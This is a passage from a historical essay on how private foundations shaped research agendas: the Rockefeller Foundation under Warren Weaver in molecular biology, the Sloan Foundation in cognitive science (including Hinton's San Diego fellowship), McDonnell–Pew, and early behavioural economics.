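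The Council's conditions help explain this. It wanted hosts to have experienced investigators, technicians, instruments and money for supplies, which few American universities could offer. Meanwhile, the Rockefeller charities were making the strongest universities stronger. The General Education Board, one of these charities, gave $2.5 million each to Caltech and Chicago and $2 million to Princeton. The physicist Robert Millikan, who had negotiated the fellowships with the Foundation on the Council's behalf, became head of Caltech in 1921.

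Throughout the 1920s, fellows of the Council and others brought from abroad by a sister Rockefeller charity gathered at Caltech and turned it from a small engineering school into a world centre of quantum physics. They included J. Robert Oppenheimer and Linus Pauling, whose later work on chemical bonds and proteins made him central to Weaver's plans. The Council's committees chose able people, who went to the best-equipped laboratories and learned there what was worth working on, so nobody on the committees had to prefer quantum physics.

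This was good for American physics, which had lagged behind Europe's. But it doesn't show up in a count by discipline, because a quantum theorist and an acoustics specialist would both count as physicists. A funder that chooses people without regard to topic can therefore narrow an agenda through its choice of places, and it would notice only if it tracked topics within each discipline.

### One officer's plan

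Weaver's programme came about through a chance change of staff. In September 1930 the Foundation put Herman Spoehr, a plant physiologist, in charge of the natural sciences. Spoehr wanted to develop the basic science behind agriculture and forestry, including work on photosynthesis and enzymes, but resigned within a year. Max Mason, the Foundation's president and a mathematical physicist, then looked for a physical scientist and hired Weaver, his former colleague at the University of Wisconsin. Had Spoehr stayed, the Foundation might have funded a different kind of biology. Kohler concludes that the options were open between 1929 and 1932, and that the choice of field owed much to Weaver's preference.

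Weaver's first proposal, in the autumn of 1932, was much broader than the programme he ended up with. It covered the mathematics, physics and chemistry of "vital processes", but also the earth and atmosphere, genetics, quantitative psychology, the structure of matter and the theory of probability. Mason removed most of this, and the trustees dropped the earth sciences in 1934, leaving vital processes, including genetics. A project could no longer qualify just by being interesting, and Kohler describes fit with the programme as the criterion officers used to select projects from then on.

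By the end of 1934 Weaver had chosen 39 projects: 16 in biochemistry and biophysics, ten in physiology and embryology, seven in endocrinology and nutrition, and six in genetics. The effective number of fields is 3.4 out of a possible 4, which looks diverse only because the four headings are Weaver's own. On the Council's list of fields, nearly all 39 would fall under zoology, botany or chemistry. The same funder's fellowships, awarded for ability, also went to mathematicians, psychologists and geologists.

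Weaver's narrow portfolio may still have broadened biology. His typical grant brought physical scientists and biologists together around a new technique. Harold Urey's group at Columbia used heavy water to follow chemical reactions in the body. The Svedberg in Sweden developed the ultracentrifuge, which separates large molecules by spinning them at high speed. Few biologists in 1932 had access to such tools. A funder can add to a field's methods by supporting only one kind, just as it can widen the field's range of topics by backing a single neglected one.

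Kohler's best evidence of a selection effect comes from biochemistry. Weaver thought outsiders were doing the most promising work there, and he gave most of his biochemistry grants to physicists, organic chemists, physiologists and mathematicians. The older leaders of American biochemistry were conspicuously absent from the recipients. By the late 1930s a new generation of biochemists had emerged, many of them from the Rockefeller programme, who could use isotopes and the ultracentrifuge. The discipline had changed even though its older leaders had not changed their minds. The foundation also did some steering. The Rockefeller Archive Center describes officers finding researchers whose work already crossed disciplines and persuading them to take up biological questions.

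### Project grants replace fellowships

Weaver did most of this with project grants, not fellowships. Between 1929 and 1932, the Foundation's natural sciences division spent $1.86 million on the Council's fellowships and only $368,000 on research grants to individuals. After that, it mainly gave grants of around $6,700 a year, usually for three years, to one scientist or a small group for a planned piece of work.

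Weaver had intended to combine several kinds of support, including fellowships and grants to whole institutions. When the Depression cut the Foundation's income, it suspended institutional grants and small, scattered awards, leaving medium-sized projects as the practical choice. These also suited Weaver because he could choose each project and often discreetly influence its design. Officers had little say in fellowship programmes because they believed expert committees were the best judges of fellowships. Weaver also developed fellowships in vital processes, but they were a supporting part of the programme.

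The history of molecular biology is limited evidence about fellowships, because Weaver's success, if it was one, came mostly from choosing projects that established scientists led. He and the Council also funded people at different career stages and with different sums, so their selection rules alone can't explain every difference in the results.

### The appraisal of 1934

The narrower programme met resistance inside the Foundation. The yield on its investments had fallen from 6.59% in 1929 to 4.21% in 1933, and some trustees doubted whether it should fund long-term research at all. One wanted to put much of the money into studying crime. A committee under the trustee Raymond Fosdick, a lawyer who later became the Foundation's president, reviewed the whole policy in 1934.

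In his report, Fosdick was unusually frank about how a funder can influence a field. He wrote that if a foundation announced an interest in anthropology or astronomy, plenty of institutions would develop a zeal for it. The Foundation's money gave it "power to establish trends and styles of intellectual endeavour", and well-meaning trustees might still choose badly. He recommended critical judgment and vigilance as safeguards but didn't propose giving up the power.

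Simon Flexner chaired the panel of experts whom Fosdick had asked about Weaver's division. He also directed the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, where heads of department pursued whatever problems they thought important. He argued that a plan would shut out some areas of research and tempt scientists into others for the sake of grants. He doubted that a mathematician should have such power over biology, and denied that physical and chemical methods amounted to a programme, since they were general tools. He suspected that some projects had won support less because they were feasible than because they "fitted into the foundation scheme".

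Another adviser, the biochemist Henry Dakin, wanted less planning and more "scientific opportunism". The physiologist William Howell shared their worry about independence, but he thought the Foundation should set long-range goals and endow a few strong institutions to pursue them. David Edsall, dean of Harvard Medical School, supported Weaver's general direction but doubted that large sums would produce quick results. He advised the Foundation to fund promising work, even if it was risky or expensive, and to avoid a comprehensive scheme.

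Fosdick told a colleague that he had got very little from the panel's reports. He largely followed Edsall, choosing projects more strictly without giving up the plan. The trustees then cut fellowships in areas unrelated to the special programmes, trimming the Council's fellowships in mathematics, physical science and medicine. They also abolished grants that universities could spend as they liked. Unease about the officers' power had prompted the review, but it increased that power because the trustees saved money by cutting what the officers did not control.

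Flexner predicted that funding would steer research, and Fosdick conceded that this was likely when he remarked on institutions developing a zeal for anthropology. It is harder to say how often it happened, because Kohler's evidence comes mainly from the Foundation's side, where a scientist who had changed direction for the money would look much like one who had always wanted to do the work. In 1936 Weaver wrote that a considerable part of his support had increased the quantity of research without significantly changing its nature or quality. He also believed that certain projects would not have happened without the programme, and gave the work of Pauling and a few others as his best examples.

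### Who looked like a leader

Weaver also cared about judging people, and in 1946 he wrote a booklet telling new officers how to do it. Barany (2018) recounts in *A postwar guide to winning a science grant* that Weaver wanted officers to travel to laboratories and get to know scientists informally, preferably while sitting on stools and smoking with them. He compared relying on letters of recommendation to buying from a catalogue. He told officers not to explain rejections and to say that a "committee" would evaluate each proposal, although no such committee existed and the officer's own opinion could decide the matter.

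Weaver thought it proper to consider personal qualities as well as intellect when awarding fellowships, because the aim was to train people who would lead their fields long after the award ended. He therefore set a higher bar for women. He assumed that many would marry and leave research, estimated without data that their scientific careers would last perhaps half as long as men's, and concluded that a woman needed "a considerably stronger than average case". He wrote that race, religion and politics were irrelevant in themselves, but that an officer should care if any of them might limit a candidate's effectiveness as a future leader.

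The reasoning is circular. If universities refuse to promote someone because of prejudice, that person is less likely to lead a field, so Weaver's rule makes the prejudice a reason to refuse the fellowship. People who already look like leaders get the support that makes them leaders, which confirms the next panel's expectations. The booklet records Weaver's advice, but Barany does not count the candidates who lost out because of it. The Council's fellowships, which other people awarded, also went overwhelmingly to men. The 1937 brochure names 32 people, and the Stanford mathematician Dorothy Manning is the only woman.

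It is uncertain how much this affected the agenda, since a rule that excludes people does not necessarily exclude their questions. But judging future leadership by personal acquaintance favours candidates whom existing leaders already know, and those candidates will often share the leaders' ideas about what matters. García Deister (2011), in *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología*, cites a later book in which Kohler argues that Weaver was less interested in solving particular problems than in helping people who worked across disciplines. If so, selecting for the person differed little from selecting for fit with the programme, because Weaver chose individuals partly for their style of research.

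### Delbrück and Watson

Max Delbrück, a German theoretical physicist already interested in biology, was the sort of person Weaver's programme could help. While working in Berlin, he co-wrote a 1935 paper on the nature of gene mutation with a geneticist and a radiation specialist. A Rockefeller fellowship took him to Caltech in 1937. He planned to study the genetics of fruit flies but soon took up phages, viruses that infect bacteria, which multiply quickly and are easy to count. The researchers who gathered around him became known as the phage group. García Deister notes that its Californian members played an important part in building the experimental systems that François Jacob later used in Paris to study how genes work.

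Delbrück was interested in biology before he received the fellowship. It let him pursue that interest full time in a laboratory where he could learn genetics, and it got him out of Nazi Germany. His move into biology was therefore mostly a selection effect, because the Foundation picked a physicist already heading in the direction it wanted. He chose to work on phages later, because of what he found at Caltech, and no Foundation officer had planned this.

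In 1950 James Watson went to Copenhagen to learn the biochemistry of nucleic acids on a fellowship that the drug company Merck financed and the National Research Council administered. He became convinced that X-ray studies would reveal the structure of DNA, and in 1951 he moved to the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge. Watson writes in his memoir *The Double Helix* that the fellowship board in Washington objected that he was not prepared for the work and wanted him to go to a laboratory in Stockholm instead. The board eventually let him stay but gave him a shorter award. Another charity was paying him by the time he and Francis Crick worked out the double helix in 1953.

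The board had a defensible case. Watson knew little crystallography, and a fellowship to train in one subject did not obviously entitle him to switch to another. The Council had long required fellows to get permission before changing institutions, and the 1937 brochure states this condition for its Rockefeller awards. But the board evidently found it easier to judge whether Watson's new plan matched his background than whether the plan was better. A scheme that selects people for their ability can still hold them to the agenda they had when they applied. Famous cases like these two are remembered because they turned out well, so they can't show how often a board was right to refuse a change of direction.

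### Subjects the Foundation left out

Weaver based his refusals on what Kohler calls investment criteria. He looked for fields with some record of success and plenty of room to grow, where a moderate sum would produce visible results. Nutrition was important, but government agencies and drug companies already supported it, so within that field he funded only the chemistry of vitamins. Azoulay and Li now recommend that funders consider what others are funding, as Weaver did.

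In 1938 Weaver called biophysics an "orphan subject" that able young physicists hesitated to enter because they saw no reasonable prospect of a permanent job. Building it up would have required endowed chairs, new laboratories and systematic recruitment, which the Foundation was unwilling to pay for. Fellowships bring newcomers into a field for a year or two, but those newcomers have nowhere to go afterwards unless universities are creating posts. Kay notes in *Molecules, Cells, and Life* that biophysics did not mature into a discipline until well into the 1950s, although its techniques had by then done much to transform biology.

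Embryology also lost out. Weaver considered it a small but healthy field and was content to let it stay small. He expected chemical and X-ray analysis of embryos to pay off eventually, but not for some time. In the mid-1930s the Cambridge biochemist Joseph Needham and a circle of friends, including the embryologist C. H. Waddington, the crystallographer J. D. Bernal and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch, asked the Foundation to support an institute to study how molecular chemistry gives rise to the form of living things. The Foundation turned them down but supported Wrinch individually, and Weaver counted her work among the best evidence of his programme's deeper influence.

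The Cambridge plan fitted Weaver's general aim because it was interdisciplinary and relied on the physical sciences. Needham's circle, however, asked how a whole organism takes shape, whereas most of Weaver's grantees were studying parts such as proteins, enzymes and genes. The institute might well have achieved little, since much of the chemistry of development stayed out of reach for decades. But the refusal to fund it shows how a funder can back a new approach and still choose between rival versions of it at an early stage, when a single institute might have made up much of the field.

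### Did the money make the field?

Kohler credits Weaver with real changes of direction in several disciplines, above all biochemistry. Kay's survey claims more broadly that Rockefeller grants and fellowships, by crossing departmental boundaries, promoted projects that merged genetics, biochemistry, physiology and other subjects into molecular biology. In *The Molecular Vision of Life*, her book about Caltech and the Foundation, she argues that the field did not develop at random. A stronger version of the story remains popular: *A report on scientific branch creation*, a post on an online forum, says that Weaver "basically created" molecular biology by funding it very early.

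Kay also argued that the biologists at Caltech and the officers in New York shared social and political aims, so the Foundation did not need to win the biologists over. A reviewer of her book rejected this in Caltech's *Letters* column, insisting that scientists "don't think that way". The evidence for shared aims is contested, but a selection effect would require only that officers chose people who already agreed with them about what good science was.

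The historian Pnina Abir-Am challenged this account in 1982. As García Deister summarises her argument, the Foundation paid well-chosen scientists to bring the techniques and instruments of physics into biology, which Abir-Am called the "colonisation" of biology by physics. This sped up the use of molecular methods, but Abir-Am held that it did not directly produce molecular biology as a discipline, which took shape only in the 1960s. She considered the Foundation's contribution more apparent than real. During and after the Second World War, governments put far more money into research and pushed the private foundations to the margins. Steady Rockefeller funding from the 1930s therefore does not prove that the Foundation caused the discipline to emerge thirty years later.

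Four historians, Edward Yoxen, Robert Olby, Ditta Bartels and John Fuerst, each published a reply to Abir-Am in 1984, and Abir-Am answered them. Fuerst, whose reply bears most directly on the research agenda, argued that physics gave biology tools for its existing problems and also defined which problems would count as molecular biology. Yoxen had argued earlier that the Foundation organised its grants around problems partly to change what biologists accepted as an explanation. On this view, Weaver influenced the questions biologists asked, whereas on Abir-Am's view he mostly influenced their equipment.

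García Deister tests this disagreement on the operon, a group of bacterial genes that switch on and off together. Jacob and Jacques Monod described it at the Pasteur Institute in Paris in 1961. García Deister shows that the problem it solved did not exist as a single problem beforehand, although historians have often presented it as one of the fundamental problems the Foundation had set out to solve. Jacob was studying how a phage can lie dormant inside a bacterium. Monod, on a different floor, was studying how bacteria start making an enzyme when they need it. Gene regulation became a single problem for them only when they noticed that the two phenomena were alike.

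The Foundation's records support this reading. In 1945 Pauling asked it for $6 million to spend over fifteen years on the central problems of biology, and gene regulation was not on his list. Yet the Foundation supplied Monod's laboratory with equipment in the 1950s. García Deister concludes that the Foundation organised its support around transferring techniques from physics to biology rather than solving problems defined in advance. A single case can't settle this for the whole field, but it fits Weaver's emphasis on method and suggests that a funder can narrow a field's methods while leaving its members free to find questions nobody had in mind at the start.

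The dispute depends partly on what "molecular biology" means. If it means studying life with physical and chemical techniques, then Weaver's division was among its most important early patrons. If it means the discipline of the 1960s, with its own departments, journals and founding stories, the case for the Foundation is much weaker. Even in the first sense, Kohler stresses, Weaver's idea was not new, since reformers in genetics, embryology and endocrinology were already promoting chemical methods, and physicists such as Niels Bohr were predicting a revolution in biology. Weaver most plausibly sped up a change that was already under way and influenced who took part in it. Any estimate of how many years earlier the change came would be guesswork, because no comparable country or discipline had the same scientists in the 1930s but no Weaver.

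Better data could at least show whether the Foundation's fellowships narrowed along with its grants. Tournès and Lin (2024), in *Rockefeller fellows as heralds of globalization*, describe a database of 14,650 awards that the Foundation made to 13,633 people between 1914 and 1968. The project reduced about 8,000 descriptions of what fellows studied to 2,395 standard ones, grouped into 24 themes. Anyone with access could calculate the effective number of themes for each year and see whether it fell after Weaver's arrival in 1932 or after the cuts of 1934. The labels would need careful interpretation, because Foundation officers filled in the original cards and may have described a fellow's work in the terms of the programme that funded it.

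## Cognitive science under the Sloan Foundation

Cognitive science studies how people and machines perceive, remember, reason and use language. It draws on psychology, linguistics, computing and several other disciplines, and its best-known early patron was the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a New York charity that a long-time head of General Motors endowed. Weaver had mixed disciplines because he wanted particular techniques to reach biologists. From the late 1970s Sloan paid universities to get disciplines talking to one another, and left them to decide who should talk and about what. (The Sloan Research Fellowships, which go to young faculty in many sciences, are a separate programme.)

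Sloan did not start from nothing. Two earlier programmes had already picked out and trained several of the people who would matter most.

### Three weeks at RAND

In the summer of 1958, the US Social Science Research Council brought 20 social scientists to the RAND Corporation, a military research institute in California, for a three-week seminar. By some estimates, about one in eight of the world's programmers then worked for RAND or its offshoot, the System Development Corporation. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell directed the seminar, and their staff of five included the psychologist George Miller and the mathematician Marvin Minsky.

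The participants examined programs that imitated people doing complex mental tasks, and they learned to program in a language that Newell and Simon had helped create. Most social scientists who had encountered a computer thought of it as a fast calculator. Newell and Simon wanted them to see it as a machine that followed rules for handling any kind of symbol, so that a program could serve as a theory of how a person thinks.

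The historian Hunter Heyck writes in the Social Science Research Council's *Simulating Cognition* that the seminar's organisers chose participants for their scholarly ability and for their potential as "evangelists" for simulation. They were therefore selecting for both the person and fit with a programme. Heyck compared what participants published before and after the seminar and found that nearly half, counting staff, had noticeably changed their topics or methods. Robert Abelson, who had worked on the statistics of measurement, was soon simulating belief systems and presidential elections. Bert Green moved from similar work to computer models of thinking. The others mostly carried on as before, though they knew more about computers.

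Heyck warns that some participants would have made the change anyway, since they were interested enough to apply. He still gives the seminar some credit for the spread of modelling in the social sciences. But a seminar for 20 people can't have done much to cause that spread, which was slower in psychology, the discipline that Simon, Newell and Miller most wanted to change, than in other fields. By 1960 about a quarter of the articles Heyck sampled from leading journals used modelling, but the share was 48% in political science and only 18% in psychology. A decade later it had reached 31% in psychology and passed 60% in economics, political science, sociology and anthropology.

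Its influence on other funders is easier to believe. Green, Miller, Simon and Carl Hovland, another member of the staff, had been chosen by one funder, and they all helped to persuade a second, the National Institute of Mental Health, to buy computers for psychological research in the 1960s.

### Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies

In 1960 Miller and his colleague Jerome Bruner opened the Center for Cognitive Studies at Harvard with a grant from the Carnegie Corporation, another large charity. They wanted to study the mind at a time when most American experimental psychologists thought only behaviour was a fit subject for science. The centre brought in young researchers and a few senior visitors and ran until 1972.

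*Instituting the science of mind* (Cohen-Cole, 2007) names 27 of the people who passed through Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, including Noam Chomsky, Daniel Kahneman and the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan. Fifteen were psychologists, four were linguists, and none of the other six disciplines supplied more than two. The effective number of disciplines is 27² ÷ 253, or 2.9 out of 8, where 253 is the sum of the squares of the discipline headcounts. This figure is rough because the people a historian names may not be a typical sample. At least six of the 27 were women, whereas every participant in the 1958 seminar was a man.

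Cohen-Cole argues that the way the centre's researchers worked together changed. At first, the directors and their patrons thought that creative science came from searching widely for new tools, and the researchers swapped ideas and methods. Some years later, people from different disciplines were working in parallel. Counting disciplines would have missed this change, since the centre could have kept the same mix.

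Donald Norman was one of its postdoctoral fellows. His UC San Diego *Curriculum Vitae* shows that he later ran that university's Institute for Cognitive Science. He spent Sloan's money there.

### How Sloan settled on six disciplines

Most of what is known about Sloan's early decisions comes from Miller's memoir *The cognitive revolution* (2003), in which he plays a leading part. The foundation had just finished a successful programme in neuroscience, and two of its vice-presidents wanted to bridge the gap between brain and mind. Researchers at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and San Diego had different names for the work. According to Miller, this hardly mattered until 1976, when Sloan needed a name for its next step and chose San Diego's, "cognitive science".

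In 1977 Miller learned that Kenneth Klivington, a member of Sloan's staff, had been talking to Minsky and others at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and was thinking of recommending artificial intelligence for funding. Miller objected that the money would go on computers and that AI was only part of a much larger movement. His timing was good, because critics were complaining that Sloan had become part of MIT's endowment. He proposed six disciplines, of which he considered psychology, linguistics and computer science central, and neuroscience, anthropology and philosophy peripheral.

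The foundation agreed, and in 1978 a committee from the several fields met once, in Kansas City, to report on the state of the art. Its members knew their own fields and had heard of two or three interesting findings in the others. After some hours, nobody was willing to judge anybody else's field, so each member summarized their own, and Miller, Samuel Jay Keyser and Edward Walker "patched together a report" from the summaries.

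The report's only figure, which became famous, places the six disciplines at the corners of a hexagon, with a line between any two whose tools researchers were already using together. The committee found such work in 11 of the 15 possible pairs. Psycholinguistics joined psychology to linguistics, for example, and the study of how the brain evolved joined anthropology to neuroscience. The missing pairs were computer science with anthropology, and philosophy with each of computer science, anthropology and neuroscience. The figure did not rank the research questions or show which of the four gaps was worth filling.

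A second committee of experts reviewed the report, and Sloan accepted it. Howard Gardner, whose 1985 book *The Mind's New Science* was the first full history of the field, describes a hostile reception from other cognitive scientists. He thinks it came largely from readers who judged the report from within their own disciplines and felt slighted. The first committee had run into the same difficulty in Kansas City. A funder that wants to select across disciplines needs people who can compare them, and in 1978 there were very few.

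### What the money bought

Sloan gave grants to several universities on condition that they use the money to promote communication between disciplines. Miller recalls several years of flourishing seminars and symposia, and scholars who came to know and tolerate work outside their own fields. In 1979 Sloan also gave a grant to *The Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that publishes other researchers' comments alongside its articles, and it paid for part of the Cognitive Science Society's 1981 conference in Berkeley. Abelson, who had been at the 1958 seminar, gave a major address at the conference.

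Some of the apparent growth in cognitive science came from researchers relabelling what they already did. Gardner reports a joke about people waking up to discover that they had been cognitive scientists all their lives. This resembles the window dressing that Gläser and Laudel describe, though Sloan's condition at least required researchers to meet people from neighbouring disciplines.

The disciplines that Miller had called central did well. dblp's online listing, *Cognitive Science, Volume 1, 1977*, shows four research articles in the first issue of the field's new journal, and three of them deal with artificial intelligence or question-answering programs. Yet some AI researchers were uneasy about belonging to a larger field. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, wrote *Review of "The Mind's New Science" by Howard Gardner* (1986) from the standpoint of AI, and his main complaint was that the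 book did not allow "sufficient autonomy".

The hexagon left out emotion. Gardner says that cognitive scientists deliberately played down emotion, culture, history and context because including them so early would have complicated the work too much. Researchers had largely made that choice before Sloan arrived, so the foundation was not solely responsible for it, but its report built the choice into a funding plan. Neuroscience's marginal place is more surprising, because Sloan's officers had wanted to connect the mind with the brain. Still, one of the smaller grants went to Michael Gazzaniga at Cornell's medical school, and Miller credits it with starting what became cognitive neuroscience.

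Anthropology stayed marginal, but the programme brought in at least one anthropologist who changed the field's agenda. Edwin Hutchins had done fieldwork in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea before he came to San Diego in 1978 on a Sloan postdoctoral fellowship. He writes on his UC San Diego page that he "became a cognitive scientist" there. From 1984 he tried to develop a theory of distributed cognition, which treats thinking as the joint work of people and their instruments. Many colleagues dismissed it. He says that he gained the confidence to go on from a five-year MacArthur fellowship, which is awarded for originality and requires no project.

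### Many disciplines, one idea of the mind

The six disciplines were less varied than the hexagon suggests. Abrahamsen and Bechtel (2012), in *History and core themes*, write that by the mid-1970s four of them shared a picture of the mind in which thinking consists of applying rules to symbols. Psychologists built information-processing models on this picture, AI researchers wrote programs, linguists wrote grammars that generate sentences by rule, and philosophers proposed an inner "language of thought".

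If a programme appoints eight fellows, two from each of these disciplines, and all eight study how rules operate on symbols, the effective number of disciplines is 4 but the effective number of approaches is 1. A funder that counted only disciplines would consider the group broad. Eight psychologists who disagreed about the nature of thought might have served the research agenda better.

The main rival idea was the neural network, a web of simple units, loosely modelled on brain cells, that learns by changing the strengths of its connections. In 1958, the year of the RAND seminar, Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated one called the Perceptron. In a 1969 book, Minsky and Seymour Papert argued that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections could not do certain tasks, and doubted that networks would ever perform truly intelligent ones. Most of the field then abandoned neural networks.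 Minsky had taught at the RAND seminar and was one of the people Klivington consulted at MIT. If Sloan had just funded the AI of the day, as Klivington was considering, neural networks would have been among the least likely projects to get money.

### Hinton at San Diego

Donald Norman used Sloan money to bring junior scientists from several disciplines to the University of California, San Diego. One of them, in 1978, was Geoffrey Hinton, who had a doctorate in artificial intelligence and an interest in neural networks. According to the Golden Goose Award, an American prize for publicly funded research that turned out to matter, Hinton had dropped out of academia when he saw the advertisement. He applied, and San Diego rejected him. He later accepted another postdoctoral post, and within two hours San Diego called to offer him a place after all.

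Two psychologists there, David Rumelhart and James McClelland, were already looking for an alternative to rules and symbols. They had separate grants from the National Science Foundation and were working together on a network model of how people recognise letters in words. Each unit in their model stood for a letter or a word. Hinton proposed instead that a letter or word should exist only as a pattern of activity across many units, according to *From Brain to Machine*, an account from Stanford's AI institute. He also suggested that Rumelhart make reducing error an explicit goal and derive a learning procedure from it. Rumelhart worked out how to send the error signal backwards through the layers. In 1986 Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published this method, backpropagation, which developers now use to train nearly all AI systems.

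By then Hinton had left San Diego, returned for six months in 1982 to help plan a book with Rumelhart and McClelland, and left again. Their group had attracted physicists, mathematicians and neurobiologists, and Francis Crick came to its meetings. UC San Diego's *Nobel Prize Winner, 'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton* credits the book, published in two volumes in 1986, with reviving interest in networks that many scholars had dismissed.

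Hinton's appointment is a counter-example to the idea that a funder with a programme must narrow a field, though Sloan's officers did not identify neural networks themselves. They required a mixture of disciplines and left the choice of fellows to Norman, who was willing to support colleagues who disagreed with the mainstream. The appointment was also mainly a selection effect, since Hinton did not have to change his mind to join the group. With a more orthodox leader, the same grant and condition could have produced another group of researchers writing rule-based models.

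It is uncertain how much depended on the fellowship. McClelland notes that others developed backpropagation at around the same time, so the algorithm would probably have appeared anyway. Its benefits also took a long time to appear. The computers and datasets of the 1980s were too small, and Hinton himself moved on to other methods. It was not until 2012 that he and two students used it to cut the error rate in an image recognition test to about 15%, compared with about 25% for other systems. An evaluation of Sloan's programme after ten years would have counted the San Diego networks as an interesting sideline.

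### A foundation that backed rival approaches

Besides Sloan, the group had support from the Office of Naval Research and the System Development Foundation, a California charity funded by the sale of RAND's old programming offshoot. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams thanked both in their 1986 paper in *Nature*.

Sloan had spread its money across disciplines, and the differences between approaches came from the people its grantees happened to hire. The System Development Foundation instead gave large sums to groups that already had a research plan. In 1983 it paid to set up Stanford's Center for the Study of Language and Information, where philosophers, linguists and computer scientists studied meaning with the tools of formal logic. It also funded the very different work on networks at San Diego. By paying for both, the foundation sustained rival accounts of language and thought in the same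 decade, which is the kind of spread Kitcher recommends in his argument about dividing scientific labour.

The San Diego group could also survive the end of any one grant because it had money from the federal government, the Sloan Foundation and later the System Development Foundation. If a single funder had controlled the field in the 1970s and sought advice only from the field's leading figures, Rumelhart and McClelland might well have had to give up their work.

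### McDonnell–Pew and training in a second field

Sloan did not renew its initiative, and in the 1980s it turned to other fields, including behavioural economics. Around 1990 two other charities, the James S. McDonnell Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts, started a joint programme in cognitive neuroscience, which links the study of the mind with that of the brain. They set aside $12 million for the first three years.

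Pennisi reports in *Two Foundations Collaborate On Cognitive Neuroscience* that more than a dozen universities were competing for six awards of $1.2 million each over three years. Together the awards came to $7.2 million, or 60% of the total. As in Sloan's programme, then, the most important decision was which institutions to fund, and the winners would choose most of the people.

The two charities spent the rest on more specific purposes than Sloan had. Dupont's *New Funding For Cognitive Neuroscience* describes two-year research grants of $30,000 a year for exceptional postdoctoral work that other sources were unlikely to fund, with a preference for projects that joined at least two subfields of cognitive neuroscience. The charities also offered one-year training grants to scientists who wanted postdoctoral training in a new field.

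An applicant for a research grant could satisfy the preference for two subfields by adding a collaborator or a paragraph. It is much harder to fake a year in somebody else's laboratory, learning to record from neurons after a doctorate in psychology. The research grants were also non-renewable, which spared their holders the pressure of seeking a second term. But the preference for joint work penalised good ideas that needed only one subfield, and both subfields had to lie inside cognitive neuroscience, a narrower range than Sloan's six disciplines.

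Cognitive neuroscience went on to thrive. The foundations' contribution is hard to estimate, because new methods of scanning the working brain arrived in the same years and would have attracted people to the field anyway.

### Whether the disciplines merged

Forty years after the Kansas City meeting, Núñez and colleagues (2019), in *What happened to cognitive science?*, tested whether the field had become the joint enterprise its founders hoped for. They examined the departments of authors in the journal *Cognitive Science*, the patterns of citation around the journal, the subjects in which cognitive science faculty had earned their doctorates, and what the field's degree programmes taught.

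All four measures pointed to failure. Cognitive psychology had largely absorbed the field's publications, and universities did not agree on what cognitive science students should learn. Núñez and colleagues conclude that the disciplines never became a coherent interdisciplinary field. Dedre Gentner, a psychologist, had reported in 2010 that psychology's dominance grew after the journal appeared. The journal at first published mostly articles on artificial intelligence but later became largely a psychologists' journal.

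The measures count only work labelled cognitive science, which may be too narrow. If psychologists and brain scientists collaborate so well that they start a new field, cognitive neuroscience, with its own journals and posts, their papers drop out of the count. Research on neural networks largely moved to computer science, where Hinton ended up, with Canadian support. Sloan might therefore have helped start several lasting combinations of disciplines, even though the field's journal is dominated by psychology. Núñez and colleagues do show that the disciplines never merged into the single field originally intended.

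Others deny that this is a failure. Dale and colleagues (2024) cite Gentner, Andrea Bender, and Contreras Kallens and colleagues for the view that a mixed and plural arrangement is natural for cognitive science. By 2003 Miller had come to a similar view, writing that he preferred to speak of "the cognitive sciences", although the dream of a unified science still appealed to him. Whether a funder should want unity depends on the state of the field. A common curriculum in 1978 would almost certainly have taught rules and symbols, and students would have learned that neural networks were a dead end.

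None of the four measures can isolate Sloan's effect. The programme ended in the 1980s, there is no similar field without such a patron to compare, and psychology supplied by far the most people at Harvard's centre long before Sloan began. A large discipline tends to take over a joint field unless somebody keeps recruiting from the small ones, because it trains more students who can apply. If Sloan's officers wanted the hexagon to last, they needed to keep paying for anthropologists and philosophers after the first round, or to persuade universities to create posts for them.

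Universities created some posts for cognitive scientists. San Diego's group founded what the university calls the world's first department of cognitive science, and LibreTexts' *Cognitive Science or the Cognitive Sciences?* reports that 77 universities offered the subject as a programme of study in 2010. These posts gave cognitive science an advantage over the biophysics of the 1930s, which had none. Hutchins, who says that he has never held a position in a traditional discipline, calls cognitive science "something of a refuge". A funder that selects people for crossing disciplines is choosing people whom ordinary departments may not hire, and they can keep influencing the agenda only if somebody employs them when the fellowship ends.

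## Four other fields that funders helped to build

After funding cognitive science, Sloan turned to behavioural economics, which uses psychology to explain how people make economic choices. Demography, law and economics, and neural network research also grew with help from a few patrons who paid people to enter them. For each field, the record shows who chose those people and by what criteria, which topics the agenda included or left out, and where else researchers could get money.

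### Behavioural economics

Eric Wanner joined the Sloan Foundation in 1982 and wanted to bring psychology into economics. He asked the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who had advised him on a series of cognitive science books he edited, how a foundation could help. In a recollection published by the Russell Sage Foundation, a social science funder that later took over the programme, Kahneman says he told Wanner that nobody could honestly spend a lot of money on the idea, and that it was futile to support psychologists who wanted to influence economics. He advised Wanner to look for "economists who were willing to be influenced". Sloan's first grant, in 1983, let one of them, Richard Thaler, spend a year with Kahneman in Vancouver. Thaler was persuaded before he received the grant, having published an article in 1980 calling for an economics that described how people really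 behave.

According to Svorenčík and Truc's *A History of Behavioral Economics and its applications* (2022), Sloan meant to support two kinds of work when it launched its full programme in 1984. One was that of Herbert Simon, who had directed the 1958 RAND seminar. He rejected the standard theory that people choose whatever is best for them, and thought that people with limited time and knowledge settle for something good enough. The other was Kahneman and Tversky's. They kept the standard theory as a description of how a rational person would choose, and studied how real people depart from it. By 1985 their approach dominated the programme.

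Simon and Thaler had helped to found the Society for the Advancement of Behavioral Economics in 1982, and Sloan paid for the first conference the Society sponsored. Members disagreed about whether to undermine mainstream economics or add to it, and even about whether to call themselves behavioural economists. The Sloan group decided to persuade the mainstream, so it published in the leading general journals and offered formal models that other economists could use. The Society's members, many of them European, drew on sociology and other disciplines and wrote mostly for specialised journals. None of the Sloan group's well-known figures took part when the Society revived in 1992 after a four-year break.

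Sloan's choice was probably not the only reason Simon's approach lost ground. Simon had turned to cognitive science and artificial intelligence and never built a lasting community of behavioural economists, and mainstream economists disliked theories that abandoned their models. *Behavioral economics*, a set of research notes on the field's success, treats the older tradition as a natural control group for the newer one. But the two also differed in theory, timing and choice of journals, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the grants.

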